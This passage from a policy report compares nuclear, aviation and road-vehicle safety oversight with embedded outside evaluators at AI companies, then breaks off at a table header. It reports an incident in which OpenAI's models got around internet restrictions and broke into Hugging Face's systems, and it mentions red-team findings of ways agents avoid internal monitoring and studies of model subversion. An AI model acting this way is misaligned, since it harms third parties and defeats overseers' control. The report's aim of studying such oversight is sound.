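The NRC had also considered this kind of corrosion in 1993. According to its brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry argued that the corrosion was unlikely to go far because someone would detect the leak first, and the NRC agreed. This argument assumed that people would recognise evidence of a leak when they saw it.

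An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the company and the industry had not properly followed up experience from other plants, and that the agency had not put together what it knew about Davis-Besse. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. GAO said the NRC had considered the plant a good performer and had therefore inspected it less and asked fewer questions. The NRC gave the failure a red rating only after the workers had found the hole.

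### Fewer inspection hours from 2026

The NRC is now reducing its inspections. In 2025 it told inspectors to check the minimum number of examples under each procedure instead of a number in the middle of the permitted range, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). In 2026 the commissioners approved a larger revision. NRC staff estimated that it would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent, the biggest change since the Reactor Oversight Process began. Two resident inspectors will remain at each plant. In *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, the industry's trade association, NEI, supports the revision and points out that more than 1,200 hours of inspection a year will remain, apparently at each plant.

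The revision drops five of the residents' inspection procedures and keeps eight, moving the most important parts of the dropped ones into other procedures. The residents will also take over some work from the regional specialists, and the NRC commissioners told staff to train the residents for it. An engineering team will visit every three years instead of every year. A separate team checks how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems. According to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, that team will have two members instead of four and examine one area instead of four, once every three years.

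The NRC argues that some inspections took a lot of time and found little, and that plants now run these programmes well. That may be true, and fewer routine tasks could give inspectors more time for important ones. But a low number of findings is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Inspectors also found little at Davis-Besse, partly because they did not recognise what they were looking at. Giving specialist work to generalists could make that mistake more likely, depending largely on how good the new training is.

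### Boeing's factories and Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft and then checks that the factory builds each one to that design. A manufacturer must have a quality system covering 15 subjects, such as control of tools and suppliers, and FAA inspectors audit it. The FAA had 23 inspectors and 11 engineers overseeing Boeing in 2023. Five of the inspectors covered the 737 programme.

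The FAA also delegates checks to Boeing employees through its Organization Designation Authorization programme. These employees can inspect a finished aircraft on the FAA's behalf and issue its airworthiness certificate, the document that permits it to fly. This saves the FAA work, but Boeing pays the inspectors who carry out the last step before delivery. The FAA took back the authority to issue certificates for the 737 MAX in November 2019, after two fatal crashes, and for the 787 in February 2022, because of production faults.

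The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General examined this oversight from 2022 to 2024. Its audit report, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), identifies how inspectors chose their work as the main problem. The FAA had done more than 300 audits in three years, far above its minimum of 54. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. If each audit had covered a different process, covering them all would have taken nearly 70 years, even with no visits to suppliers.

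Inspectors could largely choose what to look at, and a senior FAA official told the auditors that inspectors often chose processes they already knew. They rarely came unannounced or outside the weekday first shift. The FAA's database recorded a process only if the inspector found something wrong, so nobody could tell which processes inspectors had never audited. Boeing had data on which areas and shifts of its 787 factory needed the most rework, but the inspectors did not ask for it when they assessed the factory's risks.

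Inspectors also tended to treat each fault as a separate case. Of 107 violations involving inspection and testing at the 737 factory, they classed only 3 as systemic. When they classed a violation as "isolated," Boeing could correct the immediate fault without looking for its cause.

Even the inspectors' general impression could be wrong. In August 2023, FAA officials asked to return the certificates to Boeing. The official who drafted the request thought Boeing was steadily improving, but the auditors found from that official's own data that the average number of faults per final 737 inspection had risen by almost three since December 2020. The officials also did not know that colleagues were investigating complaints of pressure on Boeing's delegated staff.

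### The missing bolts

Senior managers had not yet approved the request when a door plug flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 at about 14,800 feet on January 5, 2024. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an exit. One flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the events in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

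In September 2023, the aircraft was at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and needed new rivets next to the plug. To reach them, someone opened the plug and removed the four bolts that stopped it from sliding upward. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have led to an inspection after the plug was closed again, but nobody wrote one. The employee with the most experience of opening plugs was on leave. On the evening of September 19, when nobody from the door team was on duty, someone closed the plug without the bolts. Wall panels already covered the plug when a Boeing quality inspector signed off the area the next day, after checking paperwork that listed the rivets but not the plug.

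The FAA was still issuing every 737 MAX certificate itself, so delegation does not explain why this aircraft entered service. By the time of the FAA's final check, the finished cabin wall hid the place where the bolts should have been.

An inspector was very unlikely to be beside the right aircraft that evening, but the FAA had a much better chance of noticing that Boeing's removal process was unreliable. The instruction for the process was more than 50 pages long, and Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years. From 2018 to 2023, the instruction came up in 16 compliance cases, nine disclosed by Boeing and seven raised by the FAA. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrections each time, and its inspectors knew that the instruction had a history of problems. Yet they carried out 76 audits at Renton in the year to September 2023 and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which mentioned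 the instruction. The FAA also normally destroyed its records of such cases five years after closing them. The NTSB concluded that the FAA could not identify repeated problems of this kind with its systems for planning audits and keeping records.

### What the FAA changed

The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft for inspection and put more inspectors at Renton and at the supplier that built the fuselage. It began hiring more than 15 more inspectors and added audits at critical points of production. Senior officials started meeting Boeing every week to review metrics such as hours of rework. The FAA also limited production to 38 aircraft a month (Michigan Public, 2025), which gave Boeing a strong reason to cooperate.

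The FAA has since relaxed most of these limits. In October 2025 it raised the production cap (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA gave Boeing back the authority for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, after comparing eight months of inspections by both sides and finding similar results (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). Boeing's staff presumably knew about the comparison, so it is limited evidence of how they will behave under pressure later. Still, the FAA has a good argument for the change. It wants its inspectors to look for problems earlier in production, and only an earlier inspection could have helped in the Alaska case.

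It is too early to know whether the new oversight works better. In March 2026 the deputy inspector general told Congress that the FAA was short of inspectors and sometimes used video for inspections that should be done in person, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026). In November the inspector general opened another audit of manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*. Boeing's new 737 production line still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft, according to Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*.

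### Inspecting a company with no factory floor

Stationing inspectors on site seems to help when they know what normal looks like, can choose what to examine, and have someone who combines their observations with other people's. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had good access but didn't know enough to interpret the rust. The FAA's inspectors had plenty of freedom to choose what to examine, and they chose what they already understood. In both cases the agency held the relevant information but did not combine it.

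At an AI company, the closest equivalent to a factory floor is the computer systems that hold the code, training runs, test results and logs of what AI agents have done. Some of an inspector's work is easier there because the logs are kept, so an inspector can check what happened on the second shift without being present for it. Inspectors could also search thousands of records for a repeated fault, which FAA inspectors could not easily do with their agency's database.

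Inspectors at AI companies would find it harder to know what is normal. A reactor changes little from year to year, and inspectors can compare it with dozens of similar ones. AI developers replace their models and tools every few months, so an inspector's sense of a normal test result could soon be out of date. There are also few frontier companies to compare, and they use different systems. Inspectors would need frequent training and probably regular contact with the engineers, who are likely to notice first when a model behaves strangely.

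Inspectors' freedom to choose what to examine would need some new rules at AI companies. A nuclear plant's staff are not allowed to announce that an inspector is on the way, but a software company can usually see which files an inspector opens, so it could learn the subject of an inquiry within minutes. A rule might therefore bar managers from monitoring inspectors' searches, while letting security staff do so when they need to.

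Missing records would be as much of a problem at AI companies as they were at Renton. An inspector who examines only the safety tests a company lists will miss any model the company didn't test. At Renton, the official record did not exist, so the NTSB used a photograph in employees' text messages to work out when someone had closed the door plug. An AI inspector could similarly compare a company's declared training runs with its use of computing power, since an undeclared run still uses chips.

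Pooling inspectors' observations has to be someone's job. An inspector at one company might see a model behave oddly in a test and reasonably attribute it to a software fault, while an inspector at another company sees the same behavior. Neither has a violation to report. A central team could connect the two cases, but only if inspectors write down observations they cannot yet explain. The team would also have to rank these observations without anything like the NRC's calculation of core damage.

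## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices with some of the access their own staff have. The evaluators work for nonprofits and private firms and have no official powers, but their work is the closest thing yet to a trial of inspection at an AI company.

### The first visits

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic playing the attacker against part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The exercise revealed several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. That is a good result for such a small exercise, although much of the monitoring remained untested.

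At about the same time, METR was running a wider pilot, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating outside the companies' control. It resembled a horizontal examination of banks, since METR studied one question at four firms.

The next visit followed an incident during internal testing in which OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AI models that people cannot fully trust, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the models had done. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also too much material for a few people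 to read in six days, so they handed a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Two researchers from METR and Redwood also spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents, this time with deep access. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. It also reported that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its own *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). OpenAI might have made this change anyway, but it is the clearest case so far of a company closing a gap that embedded evaluators had reported.

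### Three promises in one month

In an essay published in September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considered key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

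On September 18, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what the evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture but would prefer pooled or government funding.

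On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

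The signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker than Altman's, because a company could keep it by hiring an auditor who never sees an internal system.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, which had tested GPT-5.5 before its release.

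OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best known. Its sources are EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

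| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 6 | Number not announced; OpenAI approves each person |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | 4 months | 6 weeks from early December 2026 |
| Systems | Employee-like access to internal tools | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
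| Staff | Evaluators can speak directly to employees | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | No interviews in the announced terms |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on the use of what employees say | One report under Transluce's editorial control, with no results about internal-only models |
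| Right to redact | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three evaluators may tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its complete findings, including anything left out of the public version, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

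METR's agreement with OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can sample checkpoints and read records of the model's attempts at tasks to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement for another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this seems a lot like contract work. Such work may well make the models safer, but the public can learn little from it about whether OpenAI is keeping its promises.

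### The dispute over Altman's pledge

Critics soon objected that OpenAI's terms fell short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other.

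Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

If Altman's words are given their ordinary meaning, the critics are right. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI's reply gives reasons to expect more access later, but the pledge did not mention a restricted first phase. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which is plausible, and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. He still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the assessors are credible.

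The limits on Apollo's conversations may matter more than the limits on models. Bank examiners compare different people's answers to the same question, but Apollo can do this only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team with a concern, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation, which would discourage an employee who did not want a manager to know.

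Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because an engineer can be mistaken about what happened on another team. But it lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of the remarks it likes least, and a reader who learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm something cannot tell how serious it was.

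### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most substantial result so far comes from METR's assessment at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

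METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

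The result depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but with substantial uncertainty. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic announced employee-like access after most of the eleven weeks had passed, so the assessment only partly tests the new terms.

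#### What readers could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they hid.

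Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since detailed evidence about how to speed up AI research could help its competitors. Still, the redactions leave outsiders dependent on METR's judgement. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently. Only people with access to the evidence could settle that disagreement.

Redactions mattered less in earlier evaluations. After the pilot with four companies early in the year, METR said that nobody had removed anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Before that, METR (2025) had made one material edit at OpenAI's request to a review of safety testing for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, removing a comparison between OpenAI's published paper and a confidential draft. The conclusions did not change, but the comparison had helped show how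 OpenAI responded to one of METR's recommendations, which readers would want to know.

#### A private estimate and a public one

During the same stay, METR checked Anthropic's public statements about this acceleration. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

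The public sentence was defensible, but it suggested more distance from 2 than the private estimate supported. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had reviewed the previous Risk Report in the spring from outside the company, with access to some non-public material. It agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). It criticised a staff survey as small and poorly designed, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

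Careful reading from outside was therefore enough to find faulty reasoning. Finding the difference between the private and public estimates required the private report, but Anthropic could in principle have sent it to METR's office. The benefit of working inside the company comes more from the interviews and from being able to request further data based on what evaluators have already seen.

### Apollo's four claims

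METR had a broad question at Anthropic and looked for any evidence that would help answer it. In its assessment at OpenAI, Apollo instead starts with four claims that would be reassuring if true and looks for evidence against each one. All four concern subversion, which here means a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors.

1. **Training did not encourage subversion.** Apollo can examine training data, checkpoints and records of OpenAI's interventions, to see whether the model earned rewards for behaviour of this kind.
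2. **Strong tests do not bring it out.** The team can run its own tests as well as reading OpenAI's results.
3. **Models have not attempted it during internal use.** The evidence includes OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged.
4. **The reasoning behind it would be detectable.** A model usually writes out intermediate steps before it acts, and monitors can search these for signs of a plan.

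The claims support each other. A clean record of internal use (the third claim) is weak evidence if the monitors could not have detected an attempt (the fourth). Passing a test is also weak evidence if the model behaved well because it recognised the test, so it helps to know what training rewarded. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, each listing the questions Apollo could not assess.

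This design tells readers in advance what would count as a bad result, and it suits a short stay by a small team. But Apollo may miss a danger unrelated to subversion, much as the Portuguese bank inspections changed lending only in the sectors the inspectors examined.

Apollo Research had argued for wider access in September, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It said that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's controls and procedures as much as on the model. These are good reasons to examine training and internal use, and the pilot covers both. But Apollo had called for access equivalent to an employee's, and it accepted considerably less.

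### Seven questions for an agreement

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that any agreement of this kind must settle, with the options for each. They wrote before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their terms, so their recommendations are a useful standard for judging those terms.

The paper recommends that evaluators start by examining three subjects: the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's four assessments deal mainly with alignment and monitoring. None appears to focus mainly on the restrictions, although OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by getting around restrictions.

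Outside evaluators need access to systems, people and documents. Charnock and colleagues propose giving them the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, plus anything else they request unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers, so the public could at least see a pattern of refusals.

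Outside evaluators can work inside a company for a fixed period, for a flexible one or continuously. The paper recommends continuous work because the technology changes quickly and someone has to check whether corrections last. Amodei's pledge meets this standard, but Apollo's four months and Transluce's six-week pilot do not. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

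Assessments could take place at the company's invitation, on an agreed schedule, after certain events, or unannounced. Charnock and colleagues want serious incidents and major changes to trigger special investigations, even where evaluators are already present. Anthropic has some experience with reviews triggered by incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it planned an independent METR review of two of its own incidents.

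The company and the evaluators should settle access, security, independence and legal protection before the work begins. Companies have a legitimate worry that an evaluator on site may come across trade secrets by accident. The paper suggests supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take home. Some of these measures would make it harder for evaluators to notice something unexpected, which is one of the main reasons for placing them inside the company.

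Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a narrow right for the company to remove sensitive information. Anthropic had a broader right over METR's November report and could redact anything non-public. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a weakness that attackers could exploit, provided it has a limit.

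The paper proposes making one senior employee responsible for responding to outside evaluators' concerns and sending serious or unresolved ones to the board or a similar body. The company would also publish which recommendations it intends to adopt. Transluce can already take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. Charnock and colleagues would add a report to a government body for particularly serious concerns that the company fails to address.

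### A contract instead of a law

Embedded evaluators can resemble resident inspectors, since they have desks on the premises, see confidential records and come to know the staff. Their legal position is different because all their rights come from an agreement with the company they are assessing.

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have a legal right of access that no company can negotiate away. Transluce's access depends on OpenAI, which approves its staff, decides which models they see, and can choose whether to offer another pilot when one ends. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has some reason to avoid conflict with the company, even if nobody there makes a threat.

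An embedded evaluator also cannot order a correction, delay a release or stop a training run. If METR reported a serious danger at Anthropic, Anthropic could legally disagree and carry on. Better access alone would not make embedded evaluation supervision in Peter Wills's sense.

Evaluators can tell the public what they think, which bank examiners generally cannot do. METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold, and researchers and politicians could read it the same day. The threat of such a report may be enough to make a company act if it cares about its reputation, but the threat is weaker if the company can remove the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader.

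Because METR is present at both companies, it could also connect what it observes at each, for example by recognising strange model behaviour at OpenAI that it had already seen at Anthropic. But the companies are competitors and both restrict what evaluators may disclose, so METR would probably need their permission to tell one about a problem at the other. A government supervisor with legal authority over both would not need that permission.

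## What regulators can learn from incidents and use after release

An inspector or evaluator inside an AI company can see how it trains and tests its models, but most people use those models outside the company. Regulators depend largely on information from companies and users to learn what goes wrong after release. Aviation and road safety agencies have collected this kind of information for decades, and new laws in Europe and the United States require AI developers to provide some of it.

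### From a count to a rate

Information about a product in use comes in three main kinds. Incident reports describe particular events, such as an engine failure or an AI agent deleting a customer's files. Usage figures show how much people use the product and for what. Detailed records, such as an aircraft's flight recorder or an agent's log of commands, let investigators reconstruct an event.

Suppose a regulator receives 20 incident reports about each of two AI models, the first used for one million sessions and the second for one billion. The first model had one reported incident per 50,000 sessions and the second had one per 50 million, so the first model's rate was 1,000 times as high. Without the session counts, the regulator might think the models were equally safe.

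An incident rate across all sessions can still obscure which uses are riskier. If all 20 of the first model's incidents came from 10,000 sessions in which it could run commands on a company's servers, the rate for that kind of use was one in 500. Sessions also vary, from a question about a recipe to a full day of work by an agent, so hours of agent work would be a better measure for some risks.

Reporting habits also affect the rate. If people reported every incident with the first model but only one in 1,000 with the second, the two models would really be equally dangerous. Even with perfect reporting, a count of 20 could plausibly arise by chance from an underlying average anywhere from about 12 to 31.

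Investigators need detailed records to learn why an incident happened, because a rate does not explain it. Such records are easy to lose. The cockpit voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines flight that lost its door plug kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time. Investigators may also lack access to the records, as METR and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face break-in. To reconstruct AI incidents, a regulator would have to require developers to preserve the model version, its instructions and its logs as soon as they suspect an incident.

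### What manufacturers and airlines must report

In the United States, 14 CFR 21.3 requires a company that holds the approval for an aircraft design or part to report certain events to the FAA, including engine failures, brake failures and fires caused by a faulty system. The company must also report a defect in a product that has left its quality system if the defect could lead to one of these events, even if it has not done so yet. *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2023), from ARSA, a trade association for repair firms, reprints the rule.

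The company must report within 24 hours of determining that a reportable failure has occurred, so a slow internal investigation can delay a report without missing the deadline. The rule also exempts failures that the company attributes to improper maintenance or use and failures that someone else has already reported (ARSA, 2023).

Airlines have their own duty to report failures, generally within 96 hours, according to ARSA's *FAA Issues InFO on Service Difficulty Reports*. The FAA collects reports of in-service failures in a central system, described in its *Order 8010.2A* (2024), and uses them to decide whether a type of aircraft needs correcting. The public can search many of the airlines' reports, but manufacturers can ask the FAA to keep commercial secrets confidential.

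Two sources make under-reporting easier to detect. If several airlines report the same cracked part and its manufacturer has reported nothing, the FAA can ask why. AI regulators mostly lack this check. California, for example, lets members of the public report AI incidents but does not require a developer's business customers to do so, although a bank or hospital using a model may be the first to notice a problem.

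### Reports from crews and data from flights

Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers often know about mistakes that caused no damage and left no official record. Since 1976, they have been able to report these to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with funding from the FAA. NASA removes the reporter's name and other identifying details before it shares a report. Except in cases of accidents or crimes, the FAA may not use the report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation another way, it usually waives the penalty if the person reported it within ten days and has a clean recent record.

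Nobody can tell how many people choose not to report incidents, so NASA warns against using the reports it receives to estimate how common a problem is. It treats the number of reports as a minimum. The reports are still valuable for discovering problems that nobody had thought to measure.

AI employees who report problems have narrower protection than pilots. California's law protects certain staff who report a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A pilot can report a confusing checklist, but an engineer who accidentally gave an agent too much access for an hour might not be covered. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation.

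Flight data programmes depend less on people's willingness to speak. An airliner records hundreds of measurements on every flight, and airlines use software to search them for events such as an approach that was too fast. Because the data include flights where nothing went wrong, an airline can calculate how often these events happen. Since 2007, US airlines have also pooled data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, so that each can compare its rate with the industry's. Before others see the results, the programme removes information that identifies airlines and crews.

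Airlines agreed to this partly because of legal protection. The FAA may not use data from an approved flight data programme to penalise an airline or its pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts, and federal law shields voluntarily submitted safety data from public-records requests. The FAA gives up some of its ability to punish in return for much better information. Missing reports are less of a problem when a machine records every flight, but airlines can choose not to join, and the software finds only the kinds of event it is programmed to detect.

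AI developers could pool data in the same way, for example by reporting how often their agents try to get around a restriction per million tasks. They would first have to agree on what counts as an attempt. They would also need to monitor their agents in similar ways, because a company with weaker monitoring would detect fewer attempts and its agents would appear safer than they are.

### Crashes involving automated driving

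US road regulators have already faced this problem. In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covers fully automated systems, such as those in robotaxis, and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human supervises. In May 2026 it applied to 106 companies.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a pedestrian or cyclist is hit. For fully automated systems, companies must also report within five days any crash after which a vehicle has to be towed, and must file monthly reports of most crashes that only damage property. The rules apply if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot leave out a crash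 because the car handed control back to the driver at the last moment.

The reporting period starts when the company hears of a crash from any source, even if it has not confirmed what happened. This avoids the delay built into the aviation rule, but it means some first reports are incomplete or mistaken.

Companies once had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this deadline forced them to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly serious crash. An AI regulator that demanded reports within hours would need staff ready to act on them.

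#### Finding the missing reports

NHTSA looks for missing crashes in police reports, news stories and customers' complaints. In August 2025 it opened an investigation of Tesla after noticing that many crashes had occurred several months or more before the company reported them. *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 100 reports with possible delays. In it, NHTSA also asks Tesla to identify any reportable crashes that customers described in complaints or warranty claims but the company never reported. Fines for breaking the crash-reporting order can reach $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

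Driver-assistance systems vary in how much they record and send back, so manufacturers never learn of some crashes and may learn of others only if the owner gets in touch. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* therefore warns that a company with better data collection may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. A regulator that treated a high crash count as proof that a system is dangerous would penalise companies for collecting better data.

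#### What the public cannot see

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, without personal details. A company may ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. In a June 2026 letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), US Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that Tesla regularly withholds such details. They also argued that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the company's automated records may leave out some of the worst crashes.

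The senators' larger complaint is that NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Tesla's chief financial officer reportedly claimed that a car using its Full Self-Driving software was "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and regulators cannot confirm or refute this from the crash reports.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defends leaving out mileage by calling the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects. The agency can ask for mileage if it investigates. It also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It already expects about 9,574 reports a year, including updates.

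This is a reasonable position for finding defects. If cars repeatedly hit parked fire engines, investigators don't need the total mileage to see that something is wrong. But the public also wants to know whether the cars are safer than human drivers, and without mileage data, the companies get to answer that question themselves. AI regulators would have less reason to leave out usage. Developers already measure it to bill customers, so reporting a quarterly total for each model and type of access should take little extra work.

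### What AI law requires so far

The table compares the four main AI laws that require incident reports. Only the European Union and California laws were in force in early December 2026.

| Law | In force | Time allowed for a first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
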